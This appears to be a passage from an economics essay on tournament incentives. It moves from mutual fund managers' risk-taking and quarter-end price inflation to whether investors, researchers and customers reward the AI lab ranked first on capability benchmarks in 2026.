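*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, published in Management Science, reports a pattern of this kind in a large sample of managers, with a roughly U-shaped relation between past performance and risk. Managers far behind their peers raised their risk, and so did managers far ahead, who were unlikely to be fired. Chen and colleagues found the opposite shape, with managers at both ends of the ranking cutting risk relative to those in the middle. Both studies support the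 idea that managers care about their jobs, but they disagree about whether a manager with a big lead takes more risk or less.

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison used data from 1992 to 1994 and found that a younger manager's chance of being dismissed depended more on performance than an older manager's did. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less unsystematic risk, which comes from a fund's own choice of shares and not from the market as a whole. A manager who is behind needs to take this kind of risk to overtake others.

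### Nudging up the year-end price

A manager can also rise in the rankings without making riskier investments. A fund's return for the year depends on the closing prices of the shares it holds on the last trading day. If a fund already holds $10 million of a small company's shares and its manager buys a few more in the last minutes of trading, the purchase may push up the price. A rise of 2% would add $200,000 to the fund's reported value, and the gain would disappear when the price fell back.

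Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues found strong evidence that some managers push up the prices of shares their funds hold at the end of each quarter. The increase ranged from 0.5% a year for funds that hold large companies to well over 2% for funds that hold small ones. It was greatest in shares held by the funds with the most to gain from extra inflows, even after allowing for the companies' size and the shares' performance.

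Last-minute buying at the end of a quarter, when managers add to shares they already hold, is some of the clearest evidence that they respond to flows. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for it, whereas a change in volatility over six months can have many causes. Savers gain nothing from this buying, and those who choose a fund by its reported return are relying on a figure that is partly false.

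### Why savers chase winners

Savers who follow past returns may be behaving sensibly. In Berk and Green's 2004 model, nobody knows how skilled a manager is, and savers learn about skill from returns. Skill is also worth less in a large fund than in a small one, partly because large purchases push up the price the fund pays.

Suppose savers believe a manager can beat the market by four percentage points a year before fees, minus one point for each $100 million in the fund. If the fee is one point, savers will keep adding money until the fund reaches $300 million, when they expect only to match the market. After a good year they raise their estimate of the manager's skill from four points to five, and the fund grows to $400 million, where they again expect only to match the market.

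In this model, savers are right to send money to last year's winning fund, even though it probably won't beat the market next year. The inflow uses up the fund's advantage, so its failure to stay on top doesn't prove that its investors were fooled.

Learning alone doesn't explain why the line is flat at the bottom. In the example, a bad year that lowered the estimate from four points to three would shrink the fund by the same $100 million. Lynch and Musto (2003), in *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns*, proposed that funds abandon the managers and methods that fail. If a bad year and a terrible year both lead to a new manager, savers can learn little about the fund's future from how bad the year was. Lynch and Musto cite earlier research in which funds replaced 10.5% of managers after a year in the bottom half of the rankings, and 5.3% after a year in the top half.

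Lynch and Musto then tested the idea by comparing poorly performing funds that changed their strategy with those that didn't. Savers reacted less to how badly a fund had done if it had changed its strategy, and the difference was significant in five of six versions of the test. The results for later returns were weaker. Poor performance predicted later returns less well when a fund had replaced its manager, but not under the other two measures of a change in strategy.

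For savers trying to judge a manager's skill, a 20% return from a volatile fund is weaker evidence than the same return from a steady one. Savers who noticed this would send the volatile fund less money, so managers would gain less from adding risk. Sirri and Tufano's data show only a small and uncertain penalty for volatility, which suggests that few savers adjusted much for it.

Fund management is a good setting in which to look for tournament behaviour, because returns are public, rankings close on a known date, and managers can add or remove risk within days. Yet economists have found only modest changes in volatility, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one predicted because managers feared for their jobs. The research gives good reason to think that savers reward top funds and that managers respond to their incentives, but it doesn't establish that people competing for such rewards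 will usually gamble. The risk it measures also falls on the funds' own investors.

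## Does capital follow the lab with the best model?

Comparing labs' valuations from 2026 with their test scores suggests that investors pay for good models, especially ones that sell, but not that ranking first on a benchmark raises a lab's valuation by itself. This evidence is more limited than the evidence on funds, where economists can compare hundreds of funds that report returns on the same dates. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and a private lab sets a new share price only when it raises money.

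### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

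Many of those changes were a lab overtaking itself. In Epoch AI's scores, 17 models set a new record between February 2024 and June 2026, but only nine of them took it from another lab:

| Date | New leader | Points above the old record |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.2 |
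| September 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 6.6 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.8 |

The median margin is two points. Since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year, so two points is roughly seven weeks of progress.

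Margins this small are hard to measure. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (90% confidence interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Another table of Epoch's estimates puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. ProPakistani nevertheless reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point and given Anthropic its first lead since 2024. An investor who wanted to back the leader that month would have been relying on a difference well within the margin of error.

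The lead changed again in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it, and Parekh still rated the two labs as level on 26 November. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between labs since GPT-4.

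### Valuations beside the ranking

When more people want to invest in a mutual fund, the fund grows, but the demand doesn't raise its price, because new savers buy in at the value of the shares the fund already holds. A company in demand can raise more money and also sell its shares at a higher price. A leading lab should therefore get a higher valuation as well as more money.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Leader on the index |
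|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI raises money at about $852 billion | OpenAI, 3.6 points ahead of Anthropic |
| Late May | Anthropic raises money at $965 billion | OpenAI, 4.0 points ahead of Anthropic |
| July | Private trades imply $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI | Anthropic, 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI |
| Early November | OpenAI raises money at $1.25 trillion | OpenAI |
| Mid-November | Anthropic lists at about $1.5 trillion | Roughly level |

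OpenAI's March round fits the argument, because OpenAI had the best model and raised $122 billion, at the valuation given by 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*. Anthropic's May round fits less well. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) dates the round's announcement to the last week of May, when Anthropic's best model was four points behind OpenAI's. That figure takes into account a model Anthropic released on 28 May, so the gap was probably closer to six points while investors were negotiating the price.

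One possible explanation is that the investors already knew about Fable 5, which appeared less than two weeks after the announcement. A lab can show investors a model before it shows the public. They may also have disagreed with Epoch's index, which OpenAI had led since December, about which model was best. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), published on 30 April, reported that Anthropic had "taken control of the AI narrative" by spring, after its coding tool went viral and it overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses.

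By July, investors valued Anthropic at about a third more than OpenAI, though it led the ranking by less than one point. That would be an enormous reward for first place if the ranking were the cause. But these prices came from the secondary market, where existing shareholders sell to other investors, and *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) notes that almost nobody was willing to sell. When so few shares are for sale, a few eager buyers can set a high price, which might fall if many shareholders wanted to sell at once.

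Having the best-scoring model did not get OpenAI the valuation it wanted. In October, when it was ahead on the index again, OpenAI sought about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that it had to lower the valuation to $1.25 trillion. That was still far more than the $852 billion of March. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November and that up to $9 billion more could follow.

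Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the implied valuation at about $1.5 trillion. A week later, with the share price back near $83, Parekh put it at about $1.2 trillion "on its traded shares". Most of the difference must come from which shares each source counted. Whether Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI depends on which valuation is used.

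### Revenue moves valuations too

Revenue explains these valuations better than the ranking does. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares the labs' run rates, which are recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, although Anthropic never led Epoch's index that year. Its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to just over $40 billion a year later.

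At July's prices, investors were paying about $18 for each dollar of Anthropic's yearly revenue and about $23 for each dollar of OpenAI's. If valuations had depended on revenue alone, Anthropic's lead would have been even larger. The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, though. 吕 explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If this made Anthropic's figure a quarter too high, investors were paying about $23 per dollar of revenue for both companies.

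OpenAI's difficulties in October support the same conclusion. Many investors had believed its run rate was $70 billion, but it turned out to be close to $50 billion. The price investors would pay for the company fell, even though its models hadn't become any worse.

The ranking can still matter. Xie Siyuan, an investor whom 吕 interviewed, said that large corporate customers often choose the most advanced models, so a lead can raise revenue and therefore valuation. Suppose taking the lead raises a lab's revenue by 10%, and investors always pay 20 times revenue. The lab's valuation also grows by 10%, but if we compared it only with labs that had the same revenue, we would conclude that the lead was worth nothing. We need to include the effect that comes through customers when asking whether labs have a reason to gamble for first place, but exclude it when asking whether investors are chasing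 rankings for their own sake.

### How share prices react to new models

With listed companies, we can look at what happens in the days around a release. An event study first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, and then treats any movement beyond that as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual daily gain when the market is flat. If α is zero, β is 1.2, and the share rises by 3% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is 1.8%.

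Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) applied this method to 392 records that AI models set on 46 benchmarks between February 2023 and March 2026. It added up the abnormal returns from two days before each record to ten days after. The total averaged 2.4% for Alphabet, Google's parent company, around Google's 64 records. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the study used Microsoft's, and their total averaged -1.3% around OpenAI's 169 records. The study's headline is "Markets don't care", although its table marks both results as statistically significant.

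The headline is probably closer to the truth. A new model often sets records on several benchmarks at once, and the study counts each record as a separate event even though the share price moved only once. Microsoft's four records all have the same abnormal return, which suggests that they came from a single release. If each OpenAI release set seven records on average, the study would have about 24 independent observations instead of 169, and the t-statistic would fall from 3.7 to about 1.4. The t-statistic measures how far a result is from zero relative to its uncertainty, and researchers usually want it to be at least about 2. If each Google release set four records, Google's t-statistic would fall from 3.5 to about 1.7.

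Investors' reaction to a model release can't be attributed to its benchmark results alone, because labs announce prices, products and partnerships on the same day. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* lists two conditions for attributing an abnormal return to an event, and AI releases often meet neither: investors must not have expected the event, and no other news can have arrived at the same time.

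Rivalry adds another difficulty. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD will rise too. An analyst who uses that index to predict Intel's return will predict too high a figure and overstate the damage. An index of AI companies would have the same problem, since one lab's record is bad news for the others.

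One of the largest market reactions to any AI model followed the release of one that didn't take the lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by about 17% in a day. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, three points below OpenAI's o1. The reaction had little to do with who was first. Investors were alarmed by how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built R1, since cheaper training might mean fewer chip sales. An event study of 152 listed companies in China's AI supply chain also found a significant effect on share prices (Li, 2025, *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*).

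Anthropic's shares have moved a lot since they began trading on 19 November, mostly for reasons other than the quality of its models. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, describes the fall on the second day as part of a wider sell-off of AI shares, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) also connects it with low enthusiasm for the whole sector. By 24 November the price had touched $76, according to *Anthropic’s stock drops and OpenAI reports protein lab results* (2026). It then passed $110 around the time the company joined a large-cap share index, which obliges funds that copy the index to buy the shares. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) records a high of $124.17 on 4 December and a drop to $114.44 the same morning. The price rose by 63% from its low to its high in ten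 days. Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch's index at the start of that period, and no change was reported during it.

### Does winning a ranking attract money?

Arena, the voting leaderboard, is the ranking people most often connect with funding. Briefly's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* quotes TechCrunch's description of it as "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles". That description is a journalist's judgement, and it comes without an example of a lab that raised more money because of its rank. Investors valued Arena itself at $1.7 billion within seven months of it becoming a company, so they evidently expect labs and customers to keep caring about rankings.

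Research on start-ups offers much better evidence. Start-ups that win contests are usually better companies, so they might have raised the money anyway. *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital* (Howell, 2017) addresses this problem by comparing companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. The study covers 87 competitions in the United States, in which 4,328 young companies presented their plans to judges. The judges scored the companies, and every company ranked above a cutoff won the round. If ten companies win, the tenth and eleventh are probably about equally good, but only the tenth can tell investors that it won. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design, because it looks for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff.

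On average, 24% of the companies later raised money from outside investors. Winning a round raised a company's chance of doing so by about 9 to 13 percentage points, and by 16 or 17 points when Howell compared only the one or two companies on each side of the cutoff. Winning helped most in final rounds when the winner received no cash, so the prize money wasn't the main reason. Judges or their firms invested in a company the judge had scored in only 0.2% of cases, so the effect wasn't simply judges investing in their own favourites. Howell concludes that winning works as a certificate of quality.

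A label can therefore attract capital even when it carries almost no information about how two companies differ. This makes it more plausible that a one-point lead on a benchmark could also attract capital. But Howell's competitions usually had several winners, with a median of four in final rounds, and the companies that gained most were those that barely won, perhaps because the top companies could impress investors without help. This is nearly the opposite of a tournament, where the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first.

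Cao (2019), in *Information Frictions in New Venture Finance*, used Product Hunt, a website that ranks each day's new technology products by users' votes, to study whether a change of rank matters more near the top. When a company such as Apple or Facebook happens to release something on the same day as start-ups do, its product usually goes to the top and pushes them down. Cao used these coincidences, along with older products that the site's staff chose to relaunch, to estimate how a worse rank affects a start-up's chance of raising early funding in the next six months.

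| Start-up's place in the daily ranking | Average chance of raising money | Loss from each downward shift |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 3.2% | 0.37 percentage points |
| Bottom half | 1.5% | 0.09 percentage points |

The loss from a shift in the top half was about four times the loss from one in the bottom half. This fits a convex relation, and because the shifts were unrelated to the products' quality, it is stronger evidence than anything in the AI data. But it gives only two points on the curve, so it can't show whether first place is worth much more than second. Investors also may not have looked at the ranking at all. It could have affected funding indirectly, because a better rank brings in users and founders who do badly may give up on the product.

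Both studies concern companies that investors know little about. The effect Cao found came mainly from teams outside the big venture capital centres, whose founders have fewer other ways to get noticed. But Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most closely watched companies in the world. An investor about to put in $5 billion can read their accounts, interview their customers and have engineers test the models, so a public ranking should add much less to what the investor knows.

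### Money for labs with no score

Some labs raise a billion dollars before they have anything to rank against other labs' models. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company that has disclosed no revenue and whose public case for the money rests mainly on one research result. Mirendil reported that a single researcher, working with AI agents, had trained a model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Flapping Airplanes, which has no product or revenue, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its valuation nine months earlier. Safe Superintelligence, reportedly worth $32 billion, has released no product or public research since it launched in 2024.

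Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation and later released a model, Inkling. It scored 148.7 on Epoch's index in July 2026, nearly 14 points below the record, or about a year behind. Even so, the company's revenue run rate had reportedly passed $100 million by September.

Investors in these companies are mostly betting on people and can't be following a benchmark rank. Mirendil's founders, for example, include a former leader of a Google DeepMind team and an engineer who built Anthropic's internal research platform. But if the investors hope that one of these labs will someday overtake the leaders, they do believe that being first will pay extremely well, and they are cheaply buying a small chance of it. The sums are small by the leaders' standards. Rojas cites a count of more than 40 such labs that have together raised over $40 billion since 2024, which is less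 than Anthropic raised in May alone.

The largest investors also tend to back several competitors. Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI's round in March, and Amazon also invested in Anthropic's round in May. Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI at least four times, bought Anthropic shares when Anthropic went public. Nvidia and Google did too, although Google trains rival models itself. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that one lab becoming dominant would be the bigger concern.

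An investor who owns part of every lab has little reason to sell one stake and buy another each time the lead changes, but could still put more new money into whichever lab is ahead. However, investors such as Nvidia and Amazon also supply the labs, and want them as customers whoever is ahead. A lab also doesn't need to be ahead to raise money. In early June, when Google's best model was about seven points behind OpenAI's, Axios noted that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

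### What would it take to test for convexity?

Even if we accepted every valuation at face value, the data couldn't tell us whether the reward for a lead is convex. To see why, let G be a lab's capability lead, which is its best score minus its best rival's, so that G is negative for a lab that is behind. A simple model of valuations would be:

percentage change in valuation = market trend + b × G + c × max(G, 0)

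The last term is zero for any lab that isn't ahead. Each point of score is therefore worth b per cent to a lab that is behind, and b + c per cent to a lab that is ahead. The relation is a straight line if c is zero and convex if c is positive. The market trend covers everything that lifts or lowers all labs together, such as interest rates or enthusiasm for AI.

Suppose there are only two labs and one leads by two points. Here are two versions of how investors might behave:

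| | Effect on leader | Effect on trailing lab | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (b = 2, c = 0) | +4% | -4% | 8 points |
| Convex (b = 0.5, c = 3) | +7% | -1% | 8 points |

The two versions give labs different incentives. If a lab is level with its rival and takes an even bet on gaining or losing two points, it gains nothing on average in the straight-line version but 3% in the convex one. Yet the gap between the two labs' valuations is eight points in both versions. The only difference is that both valuations are three points higher in one version, and a good month for AI shares would have the same effect. Data from two labs therefore can't show which version is correct unless we already know the market trend, however many times the lead changes.

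A third lab would help, because comparing two labs that are both behind gives an estimate of b alone. But the labs that usually come third don't have valuations of their own. Google's lab is part of Alphabet, which earns most of its money elsewhere, Meta's is part of a social media company, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. We could add Chinese labs, Mistral and the newer American ones, but this would bring back the problem that Spiegel and Zhang found in the fund data, because small labs grow faster than large ones and react more strongly to news.

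The private funding rounds are also hard to interpret, partly because a lab chooses when to raise money and will probably do so when things are going well. Investors and the lab may agree on a price weeks before they announce it, so it is unclear which day's ranking to compare with the price. Causation also runs the other way, because a lab with more money can buy more computing and train a better model. If a lab raised $50 billion in spring and used it to take the lead in the rankings by autumn, it would look as if the lab had attracted the money by having the best model.

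A convincing test would need daily share prices for at least three companies whose value depends mainly on their models. Anthropic now has them, and OpenAI may have them from 2027. The test would also need forecasts of each model's score from just before its release, because a share price should already include what investors expect. The analyst could then regress the abnormal return on the *unexpected* change in G, separately for releases that narrowed a gap and releases that extended a lead. Running the regression with and without revenue would show how much of the effect comes through customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks the labs' revenue, funding, staff and computing power, which would supply many of the controls.

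Such a test could take about 25 years. Suppose a lab's shares typically move by 5% a day for unrelated reasons, and taking the lead raises their price by two percentage points more than closing an equal gap from behind does. We would need about 100 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and since early 2024 one lab has taken the lead from another about four times a year.

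A quicker test, similar to Howell's and Cao's, may be possible. Epoch sometimes re-estimates its scores, which can put a different lab in first place although neither model has changed, as the two tables for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro show. If Epoch announced such a revision at a known time and the new leader's shares rose, the ranking itself would probably be the cause. This would test whether investors respond to a lab being ranked first, but it would not measure the larger rewards a lab might earn from having a model that is actually better.

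## Do researchers and customers follow the leader too?

A lab needs researchers to turn its money into a better model, and customers to pay for it. A lead in the benchmark rankings could therefore help a lab by attracting either group, even if investors ignored it. Both groups move between labs quickly, but neither follows the rankings closely.

### Where researchers go

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still at each lab two years after joining. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's results. The first column of figures below comes from SignalFire and the other two from Zeki.

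| Company | Still there after two years | Research hires per departure | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | not reported |

SignalFire's figures cover 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had the top-scoring model for most of that time, yet it kept a smaller share of its staff than Anthropic or DeepMind. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. The labs' different sizes may explain part of this imbalance. If one lab has four times as many engineers as another, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other, four people will join the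 smaller lab for each one who leaves it.

The number of hires per departure is also easy to misread, because it depends on how fast a lab can afford to grow. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If the first lab grows by 10%, it hires 200 people, or two per departure. If the second grows by 150%, it hires 1,600, or 16 per departure, even though its staff are just as likely to leave. Anthropic's figure of 22 therefore partly reflects how much money it had for hiring.

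Zeki's data on where people went are more useful. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. OpenAI led Epoch's index for about nine of those twelve months, Anthropic for less than three and Meta for none. If researchers had only wanted to work for the top-ranked lab, they would mostly have chosen OpenAI.

DeepMind made about 12 research hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023, so its ratio has fallen a long way, even though Google twice took first place on the index in 2025. Some current and former staff told Nolan that people were frustrated by Google's position in the AI race, which suggests rank matters to them. But they also mentioned low morale and cash offers from rivals, and some researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Google's Gemini models. DeepMind had also begun to delay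 some papers by six months to keep competitors from using them. A lab can therefore lose researchers because of what it does to catch up.

### How a rising valuation helps a lab hire

Labs pay researchers partly in shares, which usually become theirs over several years. Suppose a new recruit receives shares worth $1 million, a quarter of which become theirs at the end of each year, and the lab's valuation triples in the first year. If they leave at the end of that year, they give up shares worth $2.25 million, and a rival may have to offer at least that much to hire them. If the valuation had halved instead, they would give up only $375,000.

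A high valuation also means that the lab's owners give up less of the company to pay each recruit in shares, just as they give up less to fund each new data centre. Investors who raise a lab's valuation therefore help it hire, and their money also buys computing power, which top researchers say they care about. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, and some feared that AI would soon do more of their work, leaving them less time to earn high pay.

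*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth $232 billion at the listing price, an average of about $44 million each. At least 400 early employees held $100 million or more.

But new recruits gain from the *growth* of a valuation, and a lab that is already worth a lot has less room to grow. For shares in Anthropic to rise tenfold from the listing price, the company would have to be worth $15 trillion, about three times as much as Apple. For the same rise, Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, would need to reach only $51 billion. This resembles Berk and Green's model of mutual funds, in which money flowing into successful funds gradually erodes their advantage.

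Going public also makes it easier for staff to leave. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many employees would leave, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and it is too early to know whether they will.

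### Labs that are behind can pay more

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI labs by offering researchers high pay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) counts 41 publicly reported moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. The count probably misses most moves by less famous researchers, but it suggests that a lab can attract many well-known people without having the best model.

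A mutual fund that has a bad year can do little to win savers back except cut its fees. A lab that has fallen behind can offer researchers more money, if someone will fund it. Meta could use its advertising profits, so it didn't have to convince investors that it was ahead. A lab that relies on outside investors might find it much harder to raise that money after its models have disappointed them.

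But high pay didn't always keep people. Axios reports that several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI.

Senior researchers also leave large labs to start their own. Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other prominent researchers to found Discovery Loop. Success at a leading lab gives researchers the reputation they need to raise sums this large, so a lab's success can lead some of its staff to leave.

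The movement of researchers therefore seems at least partly self-correcting. Nobody seems to have compared hiring with the size of a lab's capability lead, so the top lab could still have an extra advantage in hiring, especially for the few people every lab wants. Two of Google's best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, left in the summer of 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs at the top of the index. That is some evidence that top researchers prefer the leading few labs, but not that they prefer whichever lab is first.

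### Leaving over safety

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki recorded people's reasons for leaving, so the evidence on whether safety concerns played a part comes from individual cases. The best-known ones involve OpenAI. Anthropic's founders worked there before setting up a company with more emphasis on safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he didn't join another lab.

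If researchers avoid labs they consider careless, then careless labs have a harder time building a good model, which gives labs a selfish reason to be careful. But when a lab's most worried employees leave, it loses the people most likely to object to its plans.

Anthropic kept an unusually high share of its staff when it was small and usually behind OpenAI, which would make sense if they had come for its mission. SignalFire offers other explanations, including autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of Anthropic's Claude models among programmers. Now that the company is rich and near the top of the rankings, it is even harder to tell why people join. Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* describes reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.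 One candidate admitted that they "would not be happy". An employee with $44 million in shares would have a strong personal reason to oppose such a decision.

### How customers choose a model

The best public data on customers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets app developers send requests to hundreds of models and switch between them easily. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied its daily usage from January to April 2025. New models gained users rapidly, then levelled off within a few weeks. But the new users didn't always come from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, while use of other labs' models hardly changed. When Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, no competing model showed an obvious drop, so it seems to have attracted new usage.

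Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index in March 2025, but its usage stayed below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during the study. Claude cost more than twice as much per word of input and scored 60% on one coding test (without its extra reasoning mode), compared with Gemini's 73%. At first, developers could use the new Gemini only in a free version with strict limits, which must have reduced its usage. Still, many developers paid more for a model with a lower score. Fradkin suggests they may have valued qualities the benchmarks didn't measure, or that coding tools worked better with Claude.

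Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended this work to the whole of 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage on OpenRouter, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point, xAI with a cheap, fast coding model. OpenAI never did, though it led Epoch's index for most of the year. That may be partly because many of its customers use ChatGPT or buy directly from the company.

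Most customers didn't use the most capable models. The best model in December scored just over 0.7 on the study's capability scale, but half of all usage went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people who wanted translations used models with an average of 0.32. Yet usage was most concentrated in translation, where one lab seems to have had nearly the whole market, so a lab can dominate a line of business without leading the benchmarks.

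Price matters too, but customers don't simply choose the cheapest model. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90% less than similarly capable models from labs that keep theirs private, but they had only about a quarter of the usage in December. Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same downloadable model. When a host's price was 1% higher, its usage was about 1.1% lower. That is a modest response for an identical model, and we can't infer from it how many customers would leave Anthropic for OpenAI after a price cut.

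On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Using several models might make it easier to switch, but most of these firms still gave over 90% of their business to a single model. They seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing work among them. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models during this period, so many of the firms were probably choosing between two products from the same lab.

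Customers prefer better models, but they judge them by their own tasks and budgets. Usage doesn't seem to rise more steeply near the top of general rankings, and none of these studies shows an extra gain for ranking first. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy and attracts many programmers and start-ups, so large companies probably switch models more slowly than its users do.

### Anthropic's slower quarter

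Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Matching the second-quarter rate would have required about $28 billion, so some slowdown was almost inevitable. But growth also slowed within the third quarter. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, used the $65 billion run rate reported for July to estimate that revenue barely rose in August and September. Based on the final quarterly figure, average monthly revenue in August and September was only about 7% higher than in July.

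Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a "rough patch" in how good Anthropic's models were in practice compared with others. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's new Astra impressed them. Benchmark rank explains the timing less well. Anthropic grew fastest in the first half of the year, when OpenAI led Epoch's index for almost the whole period, and slowed in a quarter that it began in first place.

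There are several other possible explanations:

- **Price cuts.** New prices and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, growth would have been 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown.
- **Weaker demand for AI.** Companies may have spent less over the summer, slowed their spending generally, or moved some work to cheaper Chinese models.
- **Too little computing power.** Anthropic may have been unable to serve everyone who wanted its models. It bought expensive computing on short contracts during the quarter, which suggests that demand had outgrown its regular supply.
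- **Concerns about data.** Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how long Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data.

OpenAI's revenue run rate kept growing between August and October, so weak demand across the industry is unlikely to be the main cause. But customers could have turned to OpenAI either because its models were better or because Anthropic had no capacity left, and the revenue figures alone can't show which.

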